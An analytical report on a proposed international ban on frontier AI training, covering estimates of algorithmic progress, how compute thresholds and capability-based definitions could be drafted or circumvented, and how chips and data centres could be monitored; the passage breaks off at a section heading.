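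The highest figures come from Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the MIRI agreement. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) found the smallest training run that had reached each of several score levels on a broad index by each date, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and his weighted average was 57-fold. The method is noisy. One level gave a twofold annual fall and another a 30,000-fold fall, the latter partly because Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level about a week apart with very different amounts of computation. Overall, Scher expects a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A reader who disputed the method still forecast a 13-fold fall for the following year.

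Scher measured catching up, which means matching a level that someone else has already reached with more computation. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible, can often learn how others got there, and can train on a better model's output (distillation). Distillation alone can produce a large apparent gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the original BERT's ability for about 3% of its training compute. Developers at the frontier have none of this help. Under a ban, developers could progress at the catch-up rate only until they matched the best models that existed when it began.

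The cost of running a model at a given level of performance is falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that this factor of three describes running a model and comes mostly from distillation, whereas Ho's original figure describes training. The newer estimate therefore doesn't confirm Ho's.

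### How much of the progress depended on bigger runs

Researchers who held the size of the training run fixed found much slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained each pair with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the six years, better data contributed a factor of 12 and better designs a factor of 3.7. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed data, and estimated annual improvement by a factor of 1.6.

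| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Designs and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach | Designs and training methods at one small size | 1.6 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training at all sizes, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, on many tests | About 6 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | About 10 times |
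| Scher | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 57 times |

One explanation for the gap is that some inventions help more as runs get bigger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach an easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to 2023 budgets, the figure was 352 times. The measured gain from this one 2017 invention therefore kept growing as people trained bigger models. By the paper's reconstruction, the transformer and one similar change, a better balance between parameters and data, account for 88% of the gains up to 2023 on a logarithmic scale.

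If that is right, a ban would also slow algorithmic progress, because it would stop the growth in scale that made old inventions more effective. Gundlach and colleagues list regulation among the limits that could do this. However, their experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and extending the results to 2023 means extrapolating over more than four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. That improvement can't have come from scale and probably came from better data. Gains from data may be shrinking for a different reason, since most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are better selections from the same web crawl.

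A ban could also slow research by preventing large experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training inventions used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computation used for each original paper. Either a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 1/250 of the level at which the MIRI agreement requires approval.

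Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and later tests that showed whether an idea works at scale, and both can take a lot of computation. The computation behind new inventions was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. But a developer barred from training above 10²⁴ FLOP only needs to know what works below that limit, and could run a full-sized test with approval. Chips for research wouldn't be scarce either. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs behind released models took 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models used most of the rest, and the ban would stop only the largest of those.

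### What happens to research when computation stops growing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard model from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of current methods, E is the computation that researchers spend on experiments, and k and λ are constants. β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. In the long run the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E, so methods keep improving at a steady pace only while the computation spent on experiments keeps growing. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that halving the growth of research computation would also halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do.

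The same equation gives a forecast for a ban that holds E constant. If A starts at 1 and was growing at rate g when the ban began, then after t years:

A = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

A threefold yearly gain means g is 1.1. With β at 1, methods improve 6.5 times over five years, an average of about 1.45 times a year. With β at 0.5 the total is 14 times, and with β at 2 it is 3.5 times. The model therefore predicts a slowdown from 3 times a year to about 1.5 if researchers keep their laboratories but can't expand them, which is close to what Patel and Han measured at a fixed scale. The agreement comes partly from the choice of β, which nobody has measured well.

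Whitfill and colleagues assume that computation for experiments, rather than the supply of researchers, limits progress. This leaves a large gap in the theory, because it rules out AI systems speeding up research by doing more of the work. The evidence also comes from only two families of models.

### Five years under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP

If training methods become r times more efficient each year, then after t years a run at the MIRI agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations performs as well as a run of 10²⁴ × rᵗ operations using the methods available when the ban began. At 3 times a year, the factor after five years is 3⁵, or 243, so a run at the ceiling matches an earlier run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. At 1.5 times a year, it matches one of about 8 × 10²⁴, and if research stops, the equivalent stays at 10²⁴.

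Leading developers rarely publish the size of their runs, so the largest runs of 2026 have to be estimated. Barnett put the frontier runs of 2025 at 10 to 100 times 10²⁴ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of about 4 times a year in the computation used to train notable models. Applied to Barnett's range, that rate would put the largest runs of 2026 between 4 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper part of this range is more likely, because a reader's comment on Scher's post gives about 2 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Even with combined growth of 3 times a year, a new lawful model would need 3.4 to 5.5 years to match the frontier of 2026, and at 1.5 times a year it would need 9 to 15 years.

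During a ban, people would still have the old frontier models as well as any new ones they trained. Multiplying all the possible gains together gives an unreliable estimate of the combined growth, for several reasons. Threefold progress a year for five years gives a factor of 243, distillation 6, a good scaffold 20, and 10,000 times the usual inference 630 by Ord's rule. The product is about 18 million, which would make a lawful run equivalent to one of 1.8 × 10³¹ FLOP.

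Improvements overlap, so multiplying their separate gains overstates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the inventions they had tested one at a time, the total gain was 7.9 times, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7 times. Categories of improvement also overlap. Scher's rates already include distillation and post-training, and they include extra inference because he scored reasoning models at their highest effort. Multiplying his rate of 20 times a year by a further gain from distillation or inference counts that gain twice.

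Other factors have limits. The sixfold gain from distillation disappears as the lawful run approaches the old frontier, and gains from scaffolds level off. Developers already use scaffolds and long reasoning with today's models, so the estimate should count only the improvement on current practice.

A better rule takes whichever is stronger, the old frontier or the new lawful run, and then allows for better use of it:

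best system = max(F, 10²⁴ × rᵗ) × u

F is the size of the largest run before the ban, and u is the gain from new scaffolds and heavier inference. The next table uses 10²⁶ for F and 10 for u. If computation grows by a factor of 4 a year and methods improve by a factor of 3, ordinary progress is a factor of 12 a year. The six to twelve months of progress that heavy inference may be worth would then be a factor of 3.5 to 12, so 10 is a generous value for u. The last column gives the number of years of ordinary progress that would still have happened under the ban.

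| Yearly progress in methods during the ban | New lawful run in year five | Best system in year five | Ordinary progress in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 0.9 years |
| 1.5 times | 8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 0.9 years |
| 3 times | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2.5 years |

The last row assumes that methods improve tenfold a year with or without a ban, so ordinary progress without one is 40-fold a year. This row is the least plausible because the tenfold rate comes from a period in which training runs and experiments grew and better teacher models kept arriving, and a ban would end all three.

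The rule also leaves out better post-training of old models, which the agreement allows up to 10²³ FLOP per run, so the first rows look too safe. Epoch AI says there is too little public data to estimate a trend for post-training, although most recent gains have come from it. If post-training methods improved threefold a year and the gains applied fully to the old frontier models, the third row would become 2.4 × 10²⁹, or more than three years of ordinary progress.

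The result therefore depends most on how fast methods improve once nobody has a better model to copy. A tenfold error in u changes the result by about a year, but raising r from 3 to 10 makes the lawful run in year five about 400 times larger, and the difference grows every year the ban lasts.

### When existing models do the research

The MIRI drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models could add little to research on superintelligence, and newer evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400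 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days.

By these numbers, agents help staff substantially but fall well short of replacing them. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% probably overstates agents' success on research in general. If a project needed five such tasks in sequence, each with an independent chance of success, agents would finish it alone about 2% of the time. The success rate doubled in seven months, though, and a person who steps in after a failure can keep the project going. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a more direct measure of output. On OpenAI's public Codex project, the share of working days on which contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in spring 2025 to about 8% a year later.

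A ban would freeze the models at roughly this level, and better scaffolds might raise it further. Whether that speeds up research depends on what limits research. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their equation with labour L in it:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

α is the share of progress that depends on labour. Suppose agents multiply labour by 100 while the computation for experiments stays fixed, and suppose λ is 1. With α at 0.5, research goes 10 times faster. With α at 0.1, it goes only 1.6 times faster. Using the earlier formula with β at 1, five years then bring a gain of 56 times in the first case and 10 in the second, compared with 6.5 without the agents. Even the larger figure is below 243, because a single increase in labour speeds research up once and doesn't keep it growing exponentially.

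The dangerous case is the feedback loop Drexler described, in which better methods produce more or better AI researchers. If labour grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A changes in proportion to A^(αλ−β). Each improvement then makes the next one come sooner if αλ is greater than β, and the loop dies out if it is smaller. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of the corresponding ratio fall on both sides of the threshold, and that they are too high because they leave out the gains that came from larger training runs. Ho thinks such a loop is less likely than he used to, but still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Progress that fast would make a run allowed under the ban equivalent to one of 10²⁹ FLOP within twelve months.

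The loop may be slower for other reasons. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results. The coordination failures in multi-agent experiments are a small example of this problem. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of training data would slow an acceleration without stopping it. However, Patel and Han cite a remark by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that much past progress in data came from trying different selections and measuring the results, which automated researchers could do in small runs.

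Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that once existing models can automate AI research, they can drive progress through inference alone, and restrictions on human researchers lose most of their force.

### Stop, long delay or short delay

The case that a ban would stop general AI depends on methods no longer improving, or barely improving. If research were restricted and the size of runs frozen, the only gain left would be a one-off from better use, worth about a year of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this case because they suggest that much past progress needed growing runs. But Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months needs at least some restrictions on research. Those restrictions would also have to cover work by AI agents.

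The experiments at fixed scale are some evidence for a long delay. With growth of 1.5 times a year, new lawful models would take around a decade to reach the 2026 frontier, while the old models would improve mainly through better use and small amounts of further training. This is the most natural reading of the measurements for a ban that lets research continue but not expand. However, the measurements come from runs at least 100,000 times smaller than the ceiling and don't cover reinforcement learning.

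The argument that a ban would cause only a short delay is that methods have improved quickly even where computation was limited. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier under hardware restrictions, as evidence that strict controls wouldn't stop progress. DeepSeek was catching up at the time, so its progress is weaker evidence of what happens when nobody is ahead. AI researchers could make up for the lost speed, and the recent trend in OpenAI's figures makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

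Governments could respond to fast progress by lowering the ceiling each year. If progress continued at 3 times a year, the ceiling would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by year five to hold capability constant. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do that much training in three days.

All three cases also depend on how far today's models are from general capability, and estimates of training compute aren't enough to determine that. If today's models are one year of ordinary progress away, a ban that began now could fail even if research stopped the same day. If they are five years away, the same ban could hold for a long time under every row of the table, though this is less certain for the last row.

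## Defining what is banned

A ban can only restrict what its definition covers. It could prohibit training above a compute threshold, AI that reaches a set level of capability in tests, or AI that combines certain properties, such as autonomy and generality. It could also apply to whole systems of models and software, or to work with a certain purpose, including research. Each of these definitions leaves some route to general AI open and stops some harmless work.

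### Compute as a filter and as a prohibition

The dispute over compute thresholds began with reporting laws. The European Union's AI Act placed extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did the same at 10²⁶. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that nobody had justified either number. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models were also overtaking much larger ones, as when Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters.

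Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but argued that nothing else works as well at the start. A developer can calculate it before training, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without learning the developer's secrets. A threshold also spares small developers. They recommended using a threshold as a first filter. A developer who crosses it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would help decide what safeguards the model needs.

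This defence fits a reporting rule better than a ban, because later tests can clear a harmless model caught by a filter, but a ban has no later stage. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary limits based on compute only if regulators could lift them once they proved unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also advises against using compute thresholds directly for high-stakes decisions. The MIRI agreement uses compute both to identify runs that need approval and to prohibit runs above its ceiling.

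Supporters of a ban reply that the alternatives are worse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that tests for dangerous abilities can't address failures that nobody has foreseen. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments can run good tests themselves.

The two sides are now closer than they were in 2024. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes an emerging view in the literature that training thresholds are useful for choosing which models to examine but can't be the whole of a regulatory system. Ansari also found that the EU, US and British threshold schemes all leave out inference. That supports Hooker's point that training compute misses much of what makes a system capable, and Heim and Koessler's point that a threshold should only be the beginning of scrutiny.

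There is still no settled figure for the compute ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a ceiling on training, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A low ceiling stops more harmless projects, such as a large weather model, unless the ban exempts them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts, as its median estimate, that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, so even a ceiling at that level would stop more than a hundred projects. A high ceiling leaves more room for better methods to produce a dangerous model below it. A ceiling at any level misses scaffolds, extra inference, small distillation runs and collections of narrow systems.

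Hooker suggested a threshold that moves each year to a fixed percentile of the models released. That could work for reporting, but as a ban it would keep tightening regardless of the danger. If it prohibited the largest 5% of models each year, those models would be missing from the next year's releases, and the new top 5% would be smaller.

### Repairing the count

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, tried to keep compute thresholds while closing their loopholes. They examined four methods that produce a more capable model without crossing a threshold, and estimated how much training compute each one saves. One method, model expansion, builds a larger network around the parameters of a smaller trained one, so part of the new network is already trained. They were writing about reporting laws, but the last column of the table applies their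 repairs to the MIRI ceiling.

| Method | Estimated effect | Repair | With a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 14.4% more compute gives a detectable gain | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | A model trained with 9 × 10²³ breaks the limit after 1.4 × 10²³ of fine-tuning |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Up to 10 times less compute | Divide the threshold by 10 | Ceiling of 10²³ |
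| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the threshold by the same share | Ceiling between 2.4 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ |
| Extra inference | 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces about 100 times the training compute | Add the equivalent training compute | A model trained with 10²² reaches the limit at 1,000 times the usual inference |

The 15% figure comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's training compute to its error on new text. In the underlying data, the error varied by about 1% through chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos took a 2% fall as the smallest clear improvement. The error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% fall requires this much compute, relative to the original:

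0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The rule adds up separate rounds of fine-tuning, which would settle the question that the MIRI agreement leaves open about repeated runs.

The formula's weakness is that it describes pre-training, while targeted post-training can change a model with far less compute. Yin and colleagues' maths training, which also improved programming, used about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved results using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The 15% line therefore separates heavy retraining from light adjustment, but it is a poor measure of how much more capable the model became.

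Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the compute count entirely. One of their reasons was that it usually took only about 1% of pre-training compute, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. That reason has weakened, since Goemans and colleagues describe post-training as increasingly resource-intensive since late 2024. Their practical objection still holds, because developers around the world repeatedly adapt the same models. At the end of 2024, the model library Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone, and a rule that counted every modification would have to cover them all, though most were presumably harmless.

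As an alternative to the tenfold adjustment for distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering any student model whose teacher was above the threshold. This would also work when a company never releases the teacher. But in a ban, it would prohibit a small customer-service model trained on a leading chatbot's answers.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the money and compute a developer uses to build the final system, including what it uses to train its own teacher model. They exempt open models and data, because records of how people made them are unreliable and anyone can already use them. But a ban that copied this exemption would leave out the strongest open models, which may be the best starting point for further development. To stop companies from avoiding the count by publishing a half-finished model,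 Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so. They also recommend a separate threshold for money. Demonstrations written by human experts cost a lot but use no compute, so only a money threshold would count the work of experts a company paid to replace a teacher model.

### How existing laws treat modified models

The AI Act counts cumulative compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what that includes. Further development by the original developer counts as part of the same model, so the compute it uses is added to the model's total. If the developer trains on model-generated data that isn't public, the compute used to generate that data also counts, including for samples that were discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who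 generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100.

The Commission's method would therefore count the compute used to generate stored answers, which the MIRI agreement apparently leaves out. In the earlier example, that would add 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a training run of 10²³ FLOP. But compute used to generate publicly accessible data doesn't count, so a developer could lower the total by publishing the answers first.

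The guidelines also leave out the compute used to train a teacher, which the Commission's draft had counted, according to Casper and colleagues. A student's developer still has to count the compute used to generate the teacher's private answers, but this is far less than the compute used to train the teacher.

The Commission applies a looser test to companies that modify another company's model. They take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. The Commission made the limit relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit.

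California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. There is no 15% or one-third minimum for counting these later changes. The guide mentions no separate rule for distillation. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, the act requires a yearly review of its definitions and recommends that future safety laws not rely on compute alone.

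New York's legislature addressed distillation in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The original text treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The governor negotiated amendments before signing the act that brought it closer to California's law, so the original wording is more useful as a template than as a guide to what New York will enforce from January 2027. The $5 million minimum would exempt the customer-service model, but it is too high for a ban. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, $5 million buys about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the MIRI ceiling.

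Relative limits have the same problem. Suppose a ban treated a modified model as new only when the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is the Commission's threshold. The owner of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could add almost 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 670 times the MIRI cap on post-training. Even the 15% rule would allow 300 times the cap. Both rules allow the most extra training on the strongest models. In a reporting law this does limited harm, because the original developer still has to assess the model's risks. A ban needs an absolute cap, like the one in the MIRI agreement.

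### A tested level of capability

A ban based on capability applies to what an AI can do, however its developers built it, so in principle it covers every route to general AI. The Sanders and Casar bill takes this approach. The AI Act does so in part. Its legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and crossing 10²⁵ FLOP in training only creates a presumption that they do. The Commission expects that capability level to rise over time.

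A ban can't use a capability level that rises with the frontier, because each new model would make the next one easier to justify. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed level. It covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This would have included a distilled model, or one made with better methods, whatever its training compute. Legislators removed that wording from the final bill.

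Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so under a ban defined by capabilities, nobody can be sure whether a run is lawful. This problem put off the MIRI drafters. Inspectors would have to test the model as it trained, and by the time they found a banned capability, the dangerous weights might already exist.

Someone can also change the scaffold after the test. If the law banned any AI that scored above 50% on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 would have been legal with the standard scaffold, where it scored 45.9%, and illegal inside Claude Code, where it scored 55.4%. The law would then have to specify whether the model's developer, the scaffold's author or the user who combined them had broken it.

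Goemans and colleagues describe a better test, which measures what people with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. A law could fix those resources, for example a skilled team with three months and a set inference budget, and require the result to fall below the prohibited level by a set margin. A ten-point margin would cover the ordinary difference between good general scaffolds, but not specialist scaffolds like the one that nearly doubled GPT-5.4-mini's score, so a pass would need an expiry date.

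Chance also affects test scores. A system that solves 55% of problems in the long run will score below 50% on a 100-problem test about 13% of the time. If its owner may run the test five times and submit the lowest score, the system has about an even chance of passing with a score below 50%. The authority would have to run the test itself and decide in advance how many attempts count.

The test a ban uses determines which harmless systems it might also prohibit. A rule based on coding scores could prohibit a tool that only does programming, while one based on broad professional exams could prohibit assistants that people already use every day. General AI built from a collection of narrow systems is the most likely to escape, because nobody would think to submit the collection for testing as one AI.

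### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* applies its strictest rules to AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. This definition matches what people worry about more closely than a compute threshold does. It would not cover AlphaGo Zero, which can only play Go, or a self-driving car, which can only drive. It would also exclude a chatbot that answers questions and then stops, because the chatbot has little autonomy.

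Each property needs its own test, though, and generality is hard to define even for a reporting law. The Commission decided that it couldn't list the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do, so it used a rough criterion. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, which have to be judged case by case. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech isn't general if it can do nothing else well, and a model below the threshold is general if it is broadly competent.

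A system's autonomy depends mostly on its scaffold. A short program that tells a model to continue until it finishes can turn a chatbot into an agent. Requiring a person to approve each step can turn it back into a chatbot, at least formally, but an owner could satisfy the rule with an employee who approves everything without reading it.

Requiring all three properties also makes the ban more likely to miss dangerous systems. If each test wrongly clears a dangerous system 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one test will clear it 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and the system will escape the ban. The same requirement protects harmless systems, since a mistake on one test isn't enough to prohibit them. The harmless systems most at risk of being banned by mistake are capable general assistants that run errands without supervision, which companies already sell.

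A drafter could instead define the ban by narrower properties, as *A Narrow Path* does with AI that improves other AI and AI that can escape its environment. These properties are easier to recognise, but a system could become general without having either.

### Rules for whole systems

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, sees the AI Act's focus on "models" as a growing weakness, because systems and agents may become more important sources of risk. A ban on systems would cover scaffolds and combinations of specialist models, but it would first have to define a system. Heim and Koessler note that there is no commonly accepted distinction between a model and a system. Casper and colleagues define a system as one or more models combined with other software to do a particular task. That definition includes an email program that drafts replies, along with millions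 of other products.

The final text of SB 1047 defined a "covered model derivative" to include a copy of a covered model combined with other software. This definition would have applied to a frontier model inside a new scaffold, but not to a team of small models, because none of them would have been a covered model.

Goemans and colleagues would focus on the few systems that are much more capable than the models they are built on. They point out that most systems built on frontier models don't advance what AI can do, and that the ones that do are hard to find among so many providers. Once people know how to build a good scaffold, the method also spreads freely, so banning one company's product might not remove the capability.

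An assembly may not have a single owner. In the financial example from Tomašev and colleagues, four companies could each run one of the four agents without knowing what the others contribute, and the combination might exist for only an hour. When several organisations develop a model together, the Commission usually holds the coordinator of the group responsible. A ban could likewise hold responsible whoever runs the orchestrator. That works when one company assigns the tasks, but responsibility becomes unclear when agents hire other agents and nobody has planned the whole.

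### Rules on purpose and research

Algorithmic progress is the one route that the other definitions don't directly restrict. The Commission's guidelines, for example, don't count compute that improves a model only through what people learned from an experiment. Of the options here, only a restriction on research, like the one in the MIRI agreement, tries to slow that learning.

A ban on research into better training methods would also stop a lot of useful work. The methods that improve a general model without more compute also let a hospital build a cheaper diagnostic model and let a translation program run on a phone. Safety research is also hard to separate from ordinary improvements. Casper and colleagues would leave work done only to reduce risks to society out of the compute count, but they want developers to justify this in a report that auditors can check, because companies can present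 ordinary improvements as safety work. Some work is both, such as training InstructGPT to follow instructions, which made it easier to control and much more useful.

Rules based on a system's purpose can miss a general system sold for one job or a powerful scaffold built during ordinary product work. The Commission's treatment of the speech transcriber suggests a stronger kind of exemption. The transcriber falls outside the rules because it can't do other things well, whatever its owner intends. A ban could require anyone seeking an exemption for a narrow system to show that it can't do other things well and to provide a record of the model it came from.

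### One system under each definition

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that its developer trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the ban. The company fine-tunes it with 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, adds a scaffold that plans work and checks results, and connects five specialist tools that it trained from scratch with 10²¹ FLOP each. The system can run most of an accounting firm's work for days without help, and it handles unrelated jobs nearly as well.

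| Definition | Does it apply? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on new training runs, as in the MIRI agreement | No | Every run is below 10²² FLOP, the level for approval |
| Cumulative compute, as in SB 53 | Yes | The original run already exceeds 10²⁶, so the smallest change to the model would count too |
| The Commission's one-third rule for modifiers | No | The company would have to use 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
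| Tested capability | Yes, if inspectors test the whole system | A test of the model alone could miss it |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Probably | The answer could change if an employee approved each step |
| Whole systems | Yes | One company runs everything, so it is clear who is responsible |
| Purpose or research | Probably not | The company's purpose is accounting |

Limits on new runs don't cover this system. A limit on cumulative compute would cover it, but would also prohibit thousands of trivial modifications to the same model. The definitions that distinguish the system from those modifications all require someone to examine the finished system, and inspectors can't examine every program that calls a model.

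A drafter could therefore use computing power as a filter again, this time for systems in use. Only operators who run a general model above a certain speed would have to submit the whole system for testing. Aguirre's proposal already has a lower threshold of this kind, at which licensing or monitoring begins. *How to Catch a GPU* lists it as 10¹⁸ operations per second, the full speed of about 1,000 H100s. A large company that used the accounting system for thousands of clients might exceed that threshold, but the same system serving one firm would stay far below it.

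## Enforcing the ban

Whichever definition a government chooses, it can enforce the ban only on activity that inspectors can observe. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but a new scaffold for an old model may exist only as a text file on somebody's laptop. The table lists what a ban might regulate, from easiest to hardest to observe.

| What inspectors would check | Main measure | Readiness | Main cost |
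|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power records, site visits | Available now | Foreign inspectors in private and government sites |
| Chip sales | Tracking chips from the factory onwards | Partly in place | Licences and delays for buyers |
| Use of declared chips | Power meters, slower connections, on-chip meters | From usable now to years away | Slower or idle chips |
| Access to strong models | Identity checks, detection of mass copying | In use, with gaps | Less privacy, and risk for honest researchers |
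| Research | Interviews, auditors, criminal penalties | Precedents, but none on this scale | Free inquiry |
| Scaffold software | Tests of finished systems, monitoring of heavy use | Largely untested | Monitoring of ordinary users |

### Finding data centres and tracking chips

Scher and colleagues consider sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide because of their size and power use. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Their own limit is 16. At 700 watts each, 16 H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, while 100,000 draw 70 megawatts. Governments would therefore have to find the smaller clusters through sales records, compulsory reports, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers.

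Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and place them in declared facilities. They would then update a register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

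This part of the agreement has the strongest precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But its inspectors can measure whether uranium is missing, whereas a chip looks the same whether its work is lawful or not. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a similar weakness in power records. They can already reveal a large computing site, but can't by themselves distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often they would raise false alarms.

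Finding a site also doesn't stop its owner from openly breaking the rules. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the MIRI ceiling in under three hours, before diplomats could respond. The drafters want chips in known places partly so that other countries can disable them if sanctions and other pressure fail.

The agreement would require monitoring of new chips from the factory onward and halt production wherever inspectors couldn't monitor it. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but not sell them to outsiders. These controls are feasible because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. The drafters acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain.

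American export controls show how hard it is to follow a chip after its sale. Ansari points out that the controls depend on governments being able to check who uses a chip, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a restricted company from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the department cited a significant risk of diversion in its rule but didn't say that any had occurred.

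Another Commerce rule, in force since 19 November, uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If that estimate is right, losing overseas chips would slow a leading developer considerably but not stop it.

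### Checking what declared chips do

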